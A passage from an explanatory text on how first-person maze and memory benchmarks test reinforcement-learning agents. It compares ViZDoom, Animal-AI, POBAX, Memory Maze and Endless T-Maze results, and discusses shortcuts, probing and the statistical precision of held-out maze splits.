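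The table gives average scores on mazes the agents had not trained on. For Ordered K-item, the score is the average return adjusted for the number of objects, so a near-perfect agent scores close to 1. The percentages in the last column are the shares of walls left standing, taken from the published code, *3D Control and Reasoning without a Supercomputer* (edbeeching, 2019).

| Labyrinth: exit found | Find and return: completed | Ordered K-item: score | Two colour correlation: steps survived |
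|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7: 99.5% | 7 × 7: 95.1% | 2 items: 0.932 | 10% of walls: 1,941 |
| 9 × 9: 97.4% | 9 × 9: 81.6% | 4 items: 0.861 | 30% of walls: 1,781 |
| 11 × 11: 90.1% | 11 × 11: 64.0% | 6 items: 0.522 | 50% of walls: 1,432 |
| 13 × 13: 79.8% | 13 × 13: 52.9% | 8 items: 0.083 | 70% of walls: 1,128 |

Scores fall steadily in every scenario as difficulty rises, so the settings work as intended, but which ability the agent lacks is less clear. A 13 × 13 maze has 169 cells and a 7 × 7 maze has 49, but the time limit is the same, so some of the failures in large mazes may come from running out of time. In the eight-item scenario, objects occupy about a third of the cells, so the agent has many more chances to touch the wrong one by accident.

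Training also stopped at 200 million observations whether or not the agent was still improving. In the EgoMap experiments, a similar recurrent agent trained for 1.2 billion frames and reached about 73 per cent of the maximum return with six items. That agent also received depth images and readings of its own movement, so longer training may not explain the whole improvement. The eight-item result is uncertain too, because its standard deviation over the three runs is 0.070, almost as large as the average.

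### What the agent stores

To see whether the agent remembers the totem's colour, Beeching and colleagues recorded the 128 numbers in its hidden state during an episode of Two colour correlation. The numbers changed abruptly at step 21, when the totem first came into view, and many of them switched on or off.

The researchers then collected hidden states from 100 episodes and plotted 2,000 of them with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. The points formed three groups. One group came from the start of episodes, before the agent had seen the totem, one from episodes with a red totem, and one from episodes with a green totem. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned three sub-policies, one for exploring until the totem appears, one for collecting red objects, and one for collecting green objects.

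This is good evidence that the hidden state contains the colour, but weaker evidence that the agent remembers it, because the hidden state also depends on the current image. If the agent kept the totem in view, the same groups could appear with hardly any memory. A stronger test would change the stored colour mid-episode and check whether the agent started collecting the other kind of object.

Jaunet and colleagues examined the memory of a GRU agent in the four-item scenario. They built a tool that shows all 128 numbers in that memory over a whole episode, next to the agent's view, path and action probabilities. Three experts, including the scenario's designer, each explored the recordings for about 35 minutes.

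Several numbers in the agent's hidden state behaved like flags. Two switched on shortly before the agent collected the health pack and stayed on while it looked for the blue sphere. Another was active from the moment the agent saw the health pack until it picked it up. In one episode, the agent passed the blue sphere before it had collected the red armour. Its hidden state didn't visibly change, and a map of which parts of the image influenced the network showed no response to the sphere. When the agent came across the sphere again after collecting the first three objects, the network responded and the agent's behaviour changed.

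The agent also entered the same dead end twice, and each time it kept turning right until it faced the way out. The experts concluded that it worked on one object at a time and stored which objects it had collected, but not where it had seen the others.

If they are right, this agent was not using the spatial memory that Ordered K-item is meant to require. An agent could collect four objects in a small maze with just a four-value counter and a reasonable search strategy. But three people reached this conclusion by looking at recordings, and Jaunet and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses to test. Their agent had also trained for only 5 million frames, so the fully trained baseline may store more information.

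### Wandering or remembering

The 2019 benchmark does not compare the baseline with a memoryless agent, a human player or the shortest path, so it is difficult to tell whether an agent remembers the maze or searches it well without memory.

The success rate in Find and return does not by itself show that the baseline remembered anything about the way back. Suppose an agent forgot its starting point completely and had to search for it as if it were a second exit. If each search succeeded as often as in Labyrinth, the agent would complete 0.798 × 0.798 ≈ 64 per cent of episodes in the largest mazes, compared with the baseline's 52.9 per cent. This estimate is generous because it allows a full 2,100 steps for each search, when the two searches share them.

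Three useful comparisons are missing. Results for the same network without its GRU would show how far an agent can get by reacting only to the current image. Human scores would show whether 52.9 per cent is a poor result or a minute is too short. The shortest route through each maze would make it possible to measure wasted steps, which matters because the scenario is supposed to test efficient exploration.

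The EgoMap paper fills some of these gaps with scores for an agent that acts at random. The agent averages −0.086 on the Labyrinth test mazes, which means it finds the exit in roughly one episode in ten. In Find and return it averages −0.21, exactly the penalty for using up all the time without finding anything. Luck therefore explains little of the baseline's performance. But a random agent is a weak comparison, because it constantly turns back and walks into walls. A memoryless agent that followed corridors and turned at junctions would do much better.

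The paper also gives an upper bound of 1.0 for both scenarios. This is the total reward an agent would earn if it took no time, so no agent can quite reach it.

The paper mainly set out to test EgoMap, an agent with a spatial memory. EgoMap uses depth readings to work out where each visual feature lies in the maze and writes the feature onto a top-down grid. As the agent moves, it shifts and rotates its view of the grid to match. It can then read a summary of the whole map or search it for a particular kind of feature. The comparison agent had only a GRU but received the same information about its own movement.

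| Scenario | GRU agent | EgoMap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.694 | 0.732 | 1.0 |
| Find and return | 0.633 | 0.848 | 1.0 |
| 4 items | 2.266 | 2.291 | 2.5 |
| 6 items | 2.545 | 2.801 | 3.5 |

(These upper bounds for the item scenarios are 0.5 higher than the rewards in the 2019 description add up to, so raw returns from the two papers are not comparable.)

The map helped most in Find and return, the scenario where the agent must always return to a place it has already been. It made little difference with four items, which fits the experts' view that an agent can collect four items without knowing where they are. The benefit was larger with six.

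In one recorded six-item episode, the agent behaved as the designers had hoped. It saw the fourth object at step 5, long before it could collect it, and stored the object's features in its map. At around step 108 it picked up the third object and immediately began searching its map for the fourth. It stopped searching at step 140, when the fourth object came into view.

These results are stronger evidence of memory than of reasoning. Beeching and colleagues use "reasoning" broadly, to cover exploring, storing information and acting on it later. In a narrower sense, reasoning means combining known facts to reach a new conclusion, and the scenarios require little of that. Two colour correlation comes close, because the agent has to apply a conditional rule (if the totem is red, collect red objects). But the rule never changes, and the agent has hundreds of millions of frames to learn it. During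 an episode, it only has to detect one colour and remember it. An agent in Find and return could reason about space by working out a shortcut it had never walked, but the success rate does not measure whether it does.

### Later versions of the Two colour task

Two colour correlation has become a memory test in its own right, usually under the name ViZDoom-Two-Colors. Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, who first adopted it in *Explain My Surprise* (2022), had to repair it after finding that an agent without memory could learn to keep the totem in view at all times, even in a room full of walls that blocked the view from many angles.

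They therefore made the totem disappear after 45 steps, which made the task harder on memory, and removed many of the walls, which made navigation easier. They also hid the agent's health and rewards from it, because a change in either after it picks up an object would reveal the correct colour. Their version gives +1 for a correct object and −1 for a wrong one, and the agent now also earns 0.02 for every step it survives. Episodes last up to 1,050 steps.

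Adding a recurrent network was not enough in this version. Two recurrent agents, one of them PPO with an LSTM, survived no longer than a random agent. A transformer, which attends directly to past steps instead of compressing them into a hidden state, survived to the end with a context of 100 steps but learned nothing useful with a context of 8. An agent using the method proposed by Sorokin and colleagues also survived to the end. The method first trains an LSTM to predict rewards that are hard to foresee from the current image, then gives the LSTM's hidden state to the agent.

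The transformer succeeded even though the totem was more than 100 steps in the past for most of the episode. The agent probably used its own behaviour as a reminder, by seeing which objects it had recently collected and continuing with the same colour.

In *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023) added an oracle that receives the totem's colour throughout the episode. They compared it with two agents that learn from recorded episodes instead of by playing. Their own agent, RATE, passes a small set of memory vectors from one stretch of the episode to the next, while a standard Decision Transformer sees only a limited number of recent steps. In these experiments the totem disappears early, and an episode can last 2,100 steps.

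| Agent | Average return | Red totem | Green totem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 56.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| RATE | 41.5 | 38.2 | 44.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 24.8 | 7.2 | 42.3 |

The Decision Transformer did almost as well as RATE when the totem was green and very badly when it was red, as we would expect from an agent that collects green objects by default. With only two colours, this habit is right half the time, so the agent's average score could be mistaken for that of an agent with a fairly poor memory. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore consider the difference between the red and green scores as important as the average. Even RATE scores 15 points below the oracle, which has access to the colour.

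The same name now covers tasks of different difficulty. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes a version in which the totem stays and a harder one in which it disappears after 45 steps. Readers can't properly interpret a score unless they know which version the paper used.

Even the harder version tests only whether the agent can retain information, because the totem's colour never changes during an episode and the agent never has to replace what it has stored. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) introduces tasks in which each new cue makes the last one obsolete. Recurrent agents handled these tasks better than transformers, which often failed on anything beyond simple retention. Of the four original scenarios, Ordered K-item comes closest to testing the ability to replace stored information, because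 the agent has a new target after every object.

### Testing one ability at a time in Animal-AI

Each of the ViZDoom scenarios requires several abilities, so an agent that fails Find and return may have forgotten the way back, explored too slowly or never recognised the red object. Animal-AI, a first-person environment built with the Unity game engine, instead borrows its tasks from experiments on animals and young children, in which psychologists have to work out what a subject understands without being able to ask.

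*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version. The agent is a small animal in a square, fenced arena 40 times as wide as its body. It can move forwards or backwards, turn by six degrees at a time, or do both at once. Green balls act as food and add reward, while other objects take reward away. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and buttons by listing them in a text file, and can turn the lights off for part of an episode.

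The time penalty is much heavier than in Labyrinth. In an episode with a limit of t steps, each step subtracts 1/t from the return, so the penalty reaches 1 if the agent uses all its time. An agent that reaches food worth 1 halfway through the episode therefore scores 0.5, whereas one that reaches the exit in Labyrinth halfway through still scores about 0.9. Researchers can also set a pass mark for each task, which turns the return into a pass or a fail.

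The standard test set has 900 configurations in ten levels. Each level has 30 tasks, and each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food. The first level has food in an open arena. Levels 2 to 5 add choices, obstacles, danger zones and then food whose position the agent must infer. Level 6 repeats earlier tasks with different colours, and level 7 repeats them with the lights off for part of the time. The last three levels test whether the agent can remember hidden objects, compare quantities and use objects as tools.

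This order helps researchers explain failures. An agent that cannot get food from behind a wall in level 8 may have forgotten that the food exists or be unable to steer around the wall. Level 3 also has obstacles but doesn't require memory, so researchers can use it to check whether the agent can get around them.

Level 8 tests object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In one task outside the standard set, the agent cannot move while a green ball drops behind a blue wall, and is then free to look for the ball. In a task from the standard set, the agent sees food in the middle of a danger zone, and the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall. In both tasks, the agent has to act on something it saw earlier but can no longer see.

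According to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), the environment was first used for a competition in 2019. More than 60 entrants submitted agents without having seen the test tasks, so the agents could not practise on those exact tasks.

Animal-AI also comes with several of the reference points that the ViZDoom scenarios lack. A random agent repeats each action for several steps so that it covers some ground instead of moving back and forth in place. Another agent follows hand-written rules. In a simple foraging task, for example, it heads for any food its distance sensors detect, and when it gets stuck, it moves forward while turning left or right at random. It does not remember food it can no longer detect. People can play the same tasks with a keyboard, and the software records their path and score.

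*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines all of these. It compares PPO and Dreamer-v3 with children, random agents and hand-coded agents on three object-permanence tasks and a range of control tasks. The children did well throughout, which shows that the tasks can be solved from a first-person view. PPO and Dreamer-v3 had mixed results.

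## How to tell whether a task tests memory

A task can hide information from the agent without giving it any reason to remember. The half cheetah's observation leaves out how far the robot has run, but keeping track of that distance would not help the agent run faster. In the corridor example, a second lamp beside the doors would remove the need to remember the first, even though the agent still could not tell for most of the walk which way it was heading.

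Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, a benchmark for simulated kitchen robots, give an exact criterion. A task is memory-intensive if

J\*(history) > J\*(reactive),

where J\* is the success rate of the best possible policy of each kind. A history policy can use everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a reactive policy can use only the current observation. In the corridor the two values are 1 and ½. Nobody can calculate them for a 3D maze, because nobody knows the best policy. Researchers have to compare trained agents instead, and a trained agent can fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

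Many tasks that look like memory tests do not need memory. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without recurrent networks on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for cooperating agents. The recurrent agents scored significantly higher in 16 of them (43.2 per cent). Excluding the five fully observable scenarios raises the share to half. Memory helped in all 12 combat scenarios modelled on StarCraft, but in none of the 11 layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooking game whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates.

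The researchers also measured how far the agents' actions depended on the past:

I(H; A | O),

which is the information that the history H carries about the action A beyond what the current observation O already gives. They compared it with the value they got after shuffling each agent's actions, which destroys any real link. The measured value was higher in all 37 scenarios. Agents therefore pick up information about the past whether or not it earns them anything, and a busy hidden state is weak evidence that a task needs memory. Tessera and colleagues say that a scenario rewards memory only if the recurrent agent both scores higher and uses its history.

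It is also possible to conclude wrongly that a task does not need memory. In Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own hands, recurrent agents did no better than reactive ones. The researchers attributed this to the agents, which never learned to use their memory well, rather than to the game.

### Memory improvability

Comparing an agent with one that has more state information helps show whether a task tests memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more state information score clearly higher than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. The paper introduces POBAX, a suite of such tasks.

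Their test first compares two agents. One has no memory and receives the normal observations. The other receives observations that contain either everything a perfect memory would have kept or the full hidden state. If the second agent scores clearly higher, the missing information is useful for the task. The researchers can then give a third agent the normal observations and a memory, and measure how much of the gap between the first two scores it closes.

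Their clearest example is a one-player version of Battleship. Four ships, covering 14 squares in total, lie hidden on a 10 × 10 grid. Each shot costs 1 point, and hitting the last ship square earns 100. The game allows three levels of observability:

- With the normal observation, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
- With perfect memory, it receives a grid marking every hit and miss so far.
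- With the full state, the grid also shows the ships.

An agent that sees the full state can finish in 14 shots and score 86. An agent that fires at random without repeating a square needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. No amount of memory could raise an agent's score to 86, because past observations never show the ships' positions. The fair ceiling is therefore the score of a good player who remembers every shot. For this game, Tao and colleagues used the average score of a policy that works out the most likely ship positions from all the shots so far.

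The choice of ceiling matters in mazes too. An agent with a map of Labyrinth would reach the exit before agents that have to explore, and the gap would be large even if remembering the explored part of the maze didn't help.

Battleship's rules also affect the floor. They forbid firing at the same square twice, and the program removes used squares from the agent's list of actions. Even the memoryless agent therefore never repeats a shot, so the gap reflects only the value of knowing where the earlier hits and misses were.

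In every POBAX task, three memory methods (PPO with a GRU, an extension of it designed for partial observability, and a transformer) scored between the floor and the ceiling. The tasks closest to first-person mazes are two DeepMind Lab mazes redrawn as flat grids, in which the agent sees only the six cells in front of it. The start and goal change but the layout doesn't, so the agent has to work out where it is in a maze it has already learned. Tao and colleagues left out a third, larger maze because its reward was so hard to find that none of the three methods could learn the task.

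A task like that third maze can't measure memory, even though it may well require it. The same is true of three of the six tasks in MIKASA-Robo-MMM, on which every policy failed all 100 trials. Overall, the best policy with memory succeeded in 10.7 per cent of trials, against 1.8 per cent for a memoryless control. Scripted planners completed about 85 per cent of their attempts across the benchmark, so the tasks are feasible. Volovikov and colleagues found that the learned policies often failed at grasping objects or opening cabinets, before memory could make a difference. In one task the robot closes an open drawer, carries an apple across the kitchen and has to reopen the same drawer. The best policy usually chose the bottom drawer, whichever one had been open.

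### Gains that do not come from memory

The phrase "other factors being equal" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Researchers often turn MuJoCo tasks into memory tests by hiding either the positions or the velocities of the robot's joints. When Tao and colleagues ran these tasks with 30 seeds each, recurrent agents with only some of the readings beat memoryless agents with all of them more often than not, including on Ant and Walker with the velocities hidden. We would expect the memoryless agents to do best, since they have all the readings and nothing to reconstruct.

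The losing agent had more information, so the recurrent network must have helped in some way other than by filling in what was missing, probably by being easier to train or better at representing a good policy. A researcher who had compared only the recurrent and memoryless agents on the masked task would have credited memory with the whole improvement. POBAX keeps just two of these tasks, Half Cheetah and Walker with the positions hidden, where the extra readings did help.

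For those two tasks, and for a grid-world problem about a rover inspecting rocks, the researchers eventually also gave the ceiling agent a recurrent network, because it learned better with one. The floor agent still had none, so the gap in the final results reflects both the value of the information and the effect of a different network. This is a minor concern for the two MuJoCo tasks, because an earlier comparison of two memoryless agents had also shown a gap.

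Ordinary training settings can raise scores without giving the agent more information or a new kind of memory. On Walker with the positions hidden, widening the network's layers from 32 to 64 units raised scores, and widening them again to 256 raised scores by a smaller amount. In the first grid maze, agents trained on 256 parallel copies of the environment generally scored better than agents trained on 64 copies for the same total number of steps. Using more copies meant fewer but larger updates.

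Tao and colleagues recommend choosing such settings once for each environment and using them for every agent. They suspect that poor tuning explains why results on POPGym, an older collection of memory tasks, seemed to show that memory does not help at Battleship.

### Memory Maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, designed a first-person task to make memory the main difficulty. Each episode has a newly generated maze of connected rooms containing three to six coloured objects. The border of the agent's image shows the colour of the object the agent has to find next. Touching that object earns 1 point, and the border then changes to another randomly chosen colour. Touching a wrong object has no effect. The walls and objects stay where they are until time runs out.

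The agent has to visit the same few objects repeatedly, so its score depends on how long each trip takes. An agent that has stored the objects' positions, the layout and its own location can take the shortest route, while one without memory has to wander until it sees the right colour.

Many other navigation tasks start the agent far from the goal, so an untrained agent may almost never earn a reward. In Memory Maze, the agent sometimes starts close to the object it needs. It can quickly learn to earn some points by walking towards an object of the right colour when it sees one, and can then improve by remembering.

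The oracle in this benchmark receives the whole layout and always takes the shortest path. A real agent must first explore, which the researchers estimate should lower its score by no more than a few points. The human scores come from one person who had played first-person games before and recorded ten episodes at each size. The table gives the original scores, which for the learned agents were measured after 100 million training steps. Later agents have scored higher.

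| | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Best agent as a share of human | 126% | 71% | 50% | 26% |

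In the largest maze, IMPALA reached 26 per cent of the human score and the standard Dreamer agent 6 per cent. At four steps per second, the oracle needed about 11 seconds per object, the person 15 seconds, IMPALA nearly a minute and Dreamer about four minutes. Training IMPALA for four times as long raised its score to 27.7, or 41 per cent of the human score, but by then the score was levelling off.

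The last Dreamer row shows results with modified training. Dreamer (here in its second version) learns from recorded stretches of 48 steps, or 12 seconds of play. It normally resets its hidden state to zero at the start of each stretch, so it gets little practice at using older information. The modified training carries the hidden state over from one stretch to the next. This improved the average score at every maze size, although the gain in the largest maze was within the variation between runs.

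The Memory Maze comparison gives an upper reference score but doesn't include a memoryless agent to provide a lower one. Less direct evidence that memory matters comes from the human player, who collected objects slowly at first and faster as the episode went on. The slow phase lasted longer in larger mazes.

The researchers also trained a Dreamer agent to predict the objects' positions from its hidden state. It received the correct positions only during training, but its score rose from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 × 13 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the 15 × 15 maze. They conclude that memory had limited the agent. The extra training could also have helped it judge distance and direction from an image, so the result is good evidence for their conclusion but does not settle it.

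The reason IMPALA did better than Dreamer in the large mazes is less clear. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that IMPALA stores only what helps it earn reward, while Dreamer's world model is trained to remember everything. But IMPALA also trained on 128 parallel copies of the environment, compared with Dreamer's eight, and the researchers say the large number was important for IMPALA's results. Given POBAX's findings, we can't attribute the difference to memory alone.

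### Reading the memory directly

A second test in Memory Maze measures what a model has stored, without requiring it to act. The test uses 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps for each of two maze sizes, recorded with a scripted explorer. A model is trained to predict the images in these recordings and then frozen. A separate network, called a probe, learns to predict the wall layout or the objects' positions from the model's internal state and the agent's position and heading. Because the model is frozen, training the probe cannot change what the model stores. Scores cover the second half of each trajectory, after the explorer has had time to look around.

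| Probe reads from | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same guess every time) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| The current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Dreamer's world model | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| The same, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| A model trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

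A constant guess predicts the walls of the large maze with 78.3 per cent accuracy, because most cells are the same in every maze. Predictions from Dreamer's world model were 80.5 per cent accurate, so the model had stored almost nothing about the layout. It had stored more about where the objects were.

In the t-SNE plot for Two colour correlation, the hidden states might have formed groups just because the agent could still see the totem. The second row avoids this problem because anything the probe can read from the current image alone counts towards the baseline. The researchers also checked that the memory wasn't in the probe itself. When the probe read from an untrained model, it did only slightly better than the constant guess.

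Probing shows that the agent has stored information, but not that it acts on that information or scores higher because of it. Probe results are therefore most useful alongside game scores. In the small maze, the carried-over version of Dreamer stored most of the layout and came close to the oracle's score.

### Shortcuts

Many DeepMind Lab mazes have a skyline in the background. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a fixed row of skyscrapers that serves as a distant landmark. An agent that can see it can get its bearings from a single image. Pasukonis and colleagues, who designed Memory Maze, object that the skyline makes it trivial for the agent to locate itself, so it doesn't have to keep track of its own movements.

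An agent that can see the skyline still needs some memory. In Wayne and colleagues' main navigation task, the goal is in a new place in every episode. Each time the agent reaches it, the program moves the agent to a random room, and the agent has to remember where the goal was. The researchers also built a "No Skyline" version, in which the agent must recognise its surroundings from the patterns and paintings on the walls.

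"Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent" measures memory by the time the agent takes to get back to the goal. This is a good measure because a reactive policy responds to the same image in the same way throughout an episode, so it cannot get faster. In 200 test mazes, the paper's agent MERLIN, which trains its memory by predicting what it will observe, returned more quickly on later visits. Two other agents, which had learned what to store from reward alone, did not, although one had an LSTM and the other had both an LSTM and a large external memory.

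An agent can also replace memory with a routine. In the DeepMind Lab water maze, the agent has to keep finding its way back to a hidden platform. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their LSTM baseline always circled the pool at roughly the same distance from the centre and didn't appear to use its memory. Their FeUdal agent searched several areas until it found the platform, then circled at the platform's distance from the centre on every later attempt. It found the platform each time in the episode they plotted. This strategy only requires the agent to remember that distance, not the platform's position.

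If the goal is in the same place in every episode, the agent can learn its location during training and doesn't have to remember it from earlier in the episode. One DeepMind Lab maze in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) works this way, with only the starting point changing. Another maze in the same study has a fixed layout but hides the goal in one of four alcoves. The agent has to remember which alcove, which takes two bits of information.

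A T-maze requires even less memory, only one bit. It is a version of the corridor with the lamp that ends in a left or right turn. POBAX includes a T-maze whose best discounted return is 4γⁿ⁺¹ for a corridor of length n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10, that is about 3.58, and guessing averages about half as much. Tao and colleagues recommend it only as a quick check that a memory method works at all. In the largest Memory Maze, by comparison, remembering which of nine rooms holds each of six objects could alone take 6 × log₂ 9 ≈ 19 bits, not counting the routes between them.

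*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of one kind of shortcut. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed some other particular thing earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that somebody has already opened the book to that page. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one past observation from it and predict the next observation just as well.

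One experiment tested the idea with simple agents looking for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent with 64 that could not. The visible path also showed the agent where to go, so this result doesn't isolate memory. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent explored, and it still reduced the capacity the agent needed. The agents had no special training to use the path.

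Designers of memory tests have to check whether the agent could leave a record in the world instead of remembering. In one MIKASA-Robo-MMM task, the robot takes four condiments off a shelf and has to put three of them back in their original order. A robot that set them down in a row could see the order without remembering it, so the rules specify where each one must go in the meantime.

### Keeping information and replacing it

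An agent that is good at retaining information may be at a disadvantage when that information goes out of date, as it can in some tasks. To test this, Shchendrigin and colleagues joined several T-mazes into an Endless T-Maze. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new left or right cue, which applies only to the next junction. A correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong turn loses 1. The corridors are either all the same length or vary at random up to a maximum.

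The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents completed every corridor, with a maximum length of five. FFM ("Fast and Forgetful Memory") stores traces of past observations that fade over time. GTrXL is a transformer adapted for reinforcement learning. The last column is the chance of guessing every turn correctly.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
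| 1, fixed length | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3, fixed length | 100 | 100 | 17 | 24 | 12.5 |
| 5, fixed length | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 10, fixed length | 100 | 100 | 61 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, varying length | 100 | 92 | 47 | 26 | 50 |
| 3, varying length | 100 | 43 | 15 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 5, varying length | 100 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10, varying length | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

FFM is the clearest example of why keeping and replacing information need separate tests. It retained a single cue almost perfectly when corridor lengths varied, but failed when it also had to replace the cue several times. It could replace the cue repeatedly when the corridors were all the same length, perhaps because its memories could then fade at the right rate.

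The LSTM has a learned "forget gate", which controls how much of the stored information is erased at each step. To test whether gates explained the LSTM's success, the researchers replaced it with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, and with a GRU, which has two gates instead of three. The plain network succeeded in only a few of the settings. The GRU did much better, but it performed worse than the LSTM on corridor lengths it had not trained on.

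GTrXL, the transformer, did no better than guessing even with one corridor, where there is no information to replace. Its failures with several corridors may have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence about its ability to replace information than they seem. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL learns poorly when rewards are rare. It succeeded every time in a simple task with frequent rewards.

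That simple task is the easiest level of Color-Cubes, their second test. The agent moves around a small grid and has to find a cube of a given colour. The harder levels have three cubes and give the agent three targets in turn. Cubes other than the current target sometimes jump to new positions, so the agent has to correct part of what it has stored and keep the rest. Every agent scored zero at both harder levels. Without a comparison to an agent that always knows where each cube is, we can't tell whether memory was the obstacle.

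Both tests use small, abstract worlds, and the first-person mazes mostly test whether agents can retain information. In Memory Maze, only the agent's own position and the target colour change during an episode, and the target colour is always visible. One of Wayne and colleagues' DeepMind Lab tasks tests a little more than retention. Each time the agent reaches the goal, doors open and close at random, so the goal is still where the agent remembers it, but the remembered route may be blocked.

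## What makes a held-out split meaningful

A maze tests exploration and memory only if the agent doesn't know it. After thousands of episodes in the same maze, an agent can memorise the route to the exit, and its score then shows no more than an Atari score does. Researchers therefore reserve some configurations for testing. What the test score shows depends on how many configurations are in the training and test sets and how the two sets differ.

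### The contextual decision process and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of configurations as a contextual Markov decision process, a POMDP in which every state has two parts, s = (s′, c). The context c identifies the configuration, for example by its random seed or full layout, and stays the same for the whole episode. It can affect the starting state, the observations, the rewards and the results of actions. The other part, s′, covers whatever can change during an episode, such as the agent's position. A distribution p(c) gives the probability of each configuration.

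A held-out split consists of a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Let R(π, C) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the configurations in a set C and weighted by p(c). The generalisation gap is then

Gap(π) = R(π, Cₜᵣₐᵢₙ) − R(π, Cₜₑₛₜ).

On Atari and MuJoCo the two sets are normally identical, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

In a first-person maze the context is hidden, because the agent sees only the walls around it. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalisation, the policy may use everything it has observed in the current episode. An agent may therefore explore a test maze and build a memory of it, but may not carry anything over to the next episode.

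The table gives the gaps for Beeching and colleagues' four ViZDoom scenarios, from each scenario's easiest setting to its hardest. The gaps are in percentage points for the two maze scenarios, normalised return for Ordered K-item, and steps survived for Two colour correlation.

| Setting | Labyrinth | Find and return | Ordered K-item | Two colour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.036 | −38 |
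| Second | 0.7 | 5.4 | 0.049 | 8 |
| Third | 5.1 | 6.9 | 0.055 | 4 |
| Hardest | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.001 | 31 |

In Find and return on 9 × 9 mazes, for example, the agent completed 87.0 per cent of episodes in the training mazes and 81.6 per cent in the test mazes, a gap of 5.4 points.

The gap in Ordered K-item is smallest with eight items, where the agent scored 0.084 in training configurations and 0.083 in test configurations. By the formula, this is almost perfect generalisation, but the gap is small only because the agent failed equally on both. A random agent would also have a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between agents with similar test scores.

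A small gap can also mean that the configurations hardly differ. The easiest version of Two colour correlation keeps only 10 per cent of its walls, so its arenas are much alike. An agent that had memorised the training arenas might therefore do just as well in the test arenas.

### How precisely 64 mazes measure a score

Beeching and colleagues used 256 configurations for training and 64 for testing. Suppose an agent always succeeds in 80 per cent of the mazes that the generator can produce and always fails in the rest. Its score on 64 randomly chosen mazes has a standard error of

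√(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. This is the most that the choice of mazes can contribute at that success rate. At the other extreme, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success in every maze would get the same long-run score on any 64 of them. Real agents fall somewhere in between.

The published error margins don't include this uncertainty. For Find and return on 9 × 9 mazes, the margin on the test score is 1.8 points. It measures the spread between three agents with different starting weights, not how the score would change with another 64 mazes.

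For that test score of 81.6 per cent, the choice of test mazes could contribute a standard error of up to 4.8 points. The 256 training mazes are also a sample and may be slightly easier or harder than average, which could contribute up to 2.1 points. The combined standard error could therefore be as high as about 5.3 points, nearly as large as the gap itself, so a single gap of this size could be due to chance in how the mazes were split. The overall pattern is more convincing, because training scores are higher than test scores in all 12 settings of Labyrinth, Find and return and Ordered K-item, although the difference is negligible in the eight-item task.

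Comparisons between two agents are more precise if both play the same 64 mazes, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But measuring one agent's absolute score at 80 per cent success with a standard error of at most 1 percentage point requires 1,600 test mazes. A maze generator can supply that many, so the only drawback is the extra testing time.

### Memorising mazes

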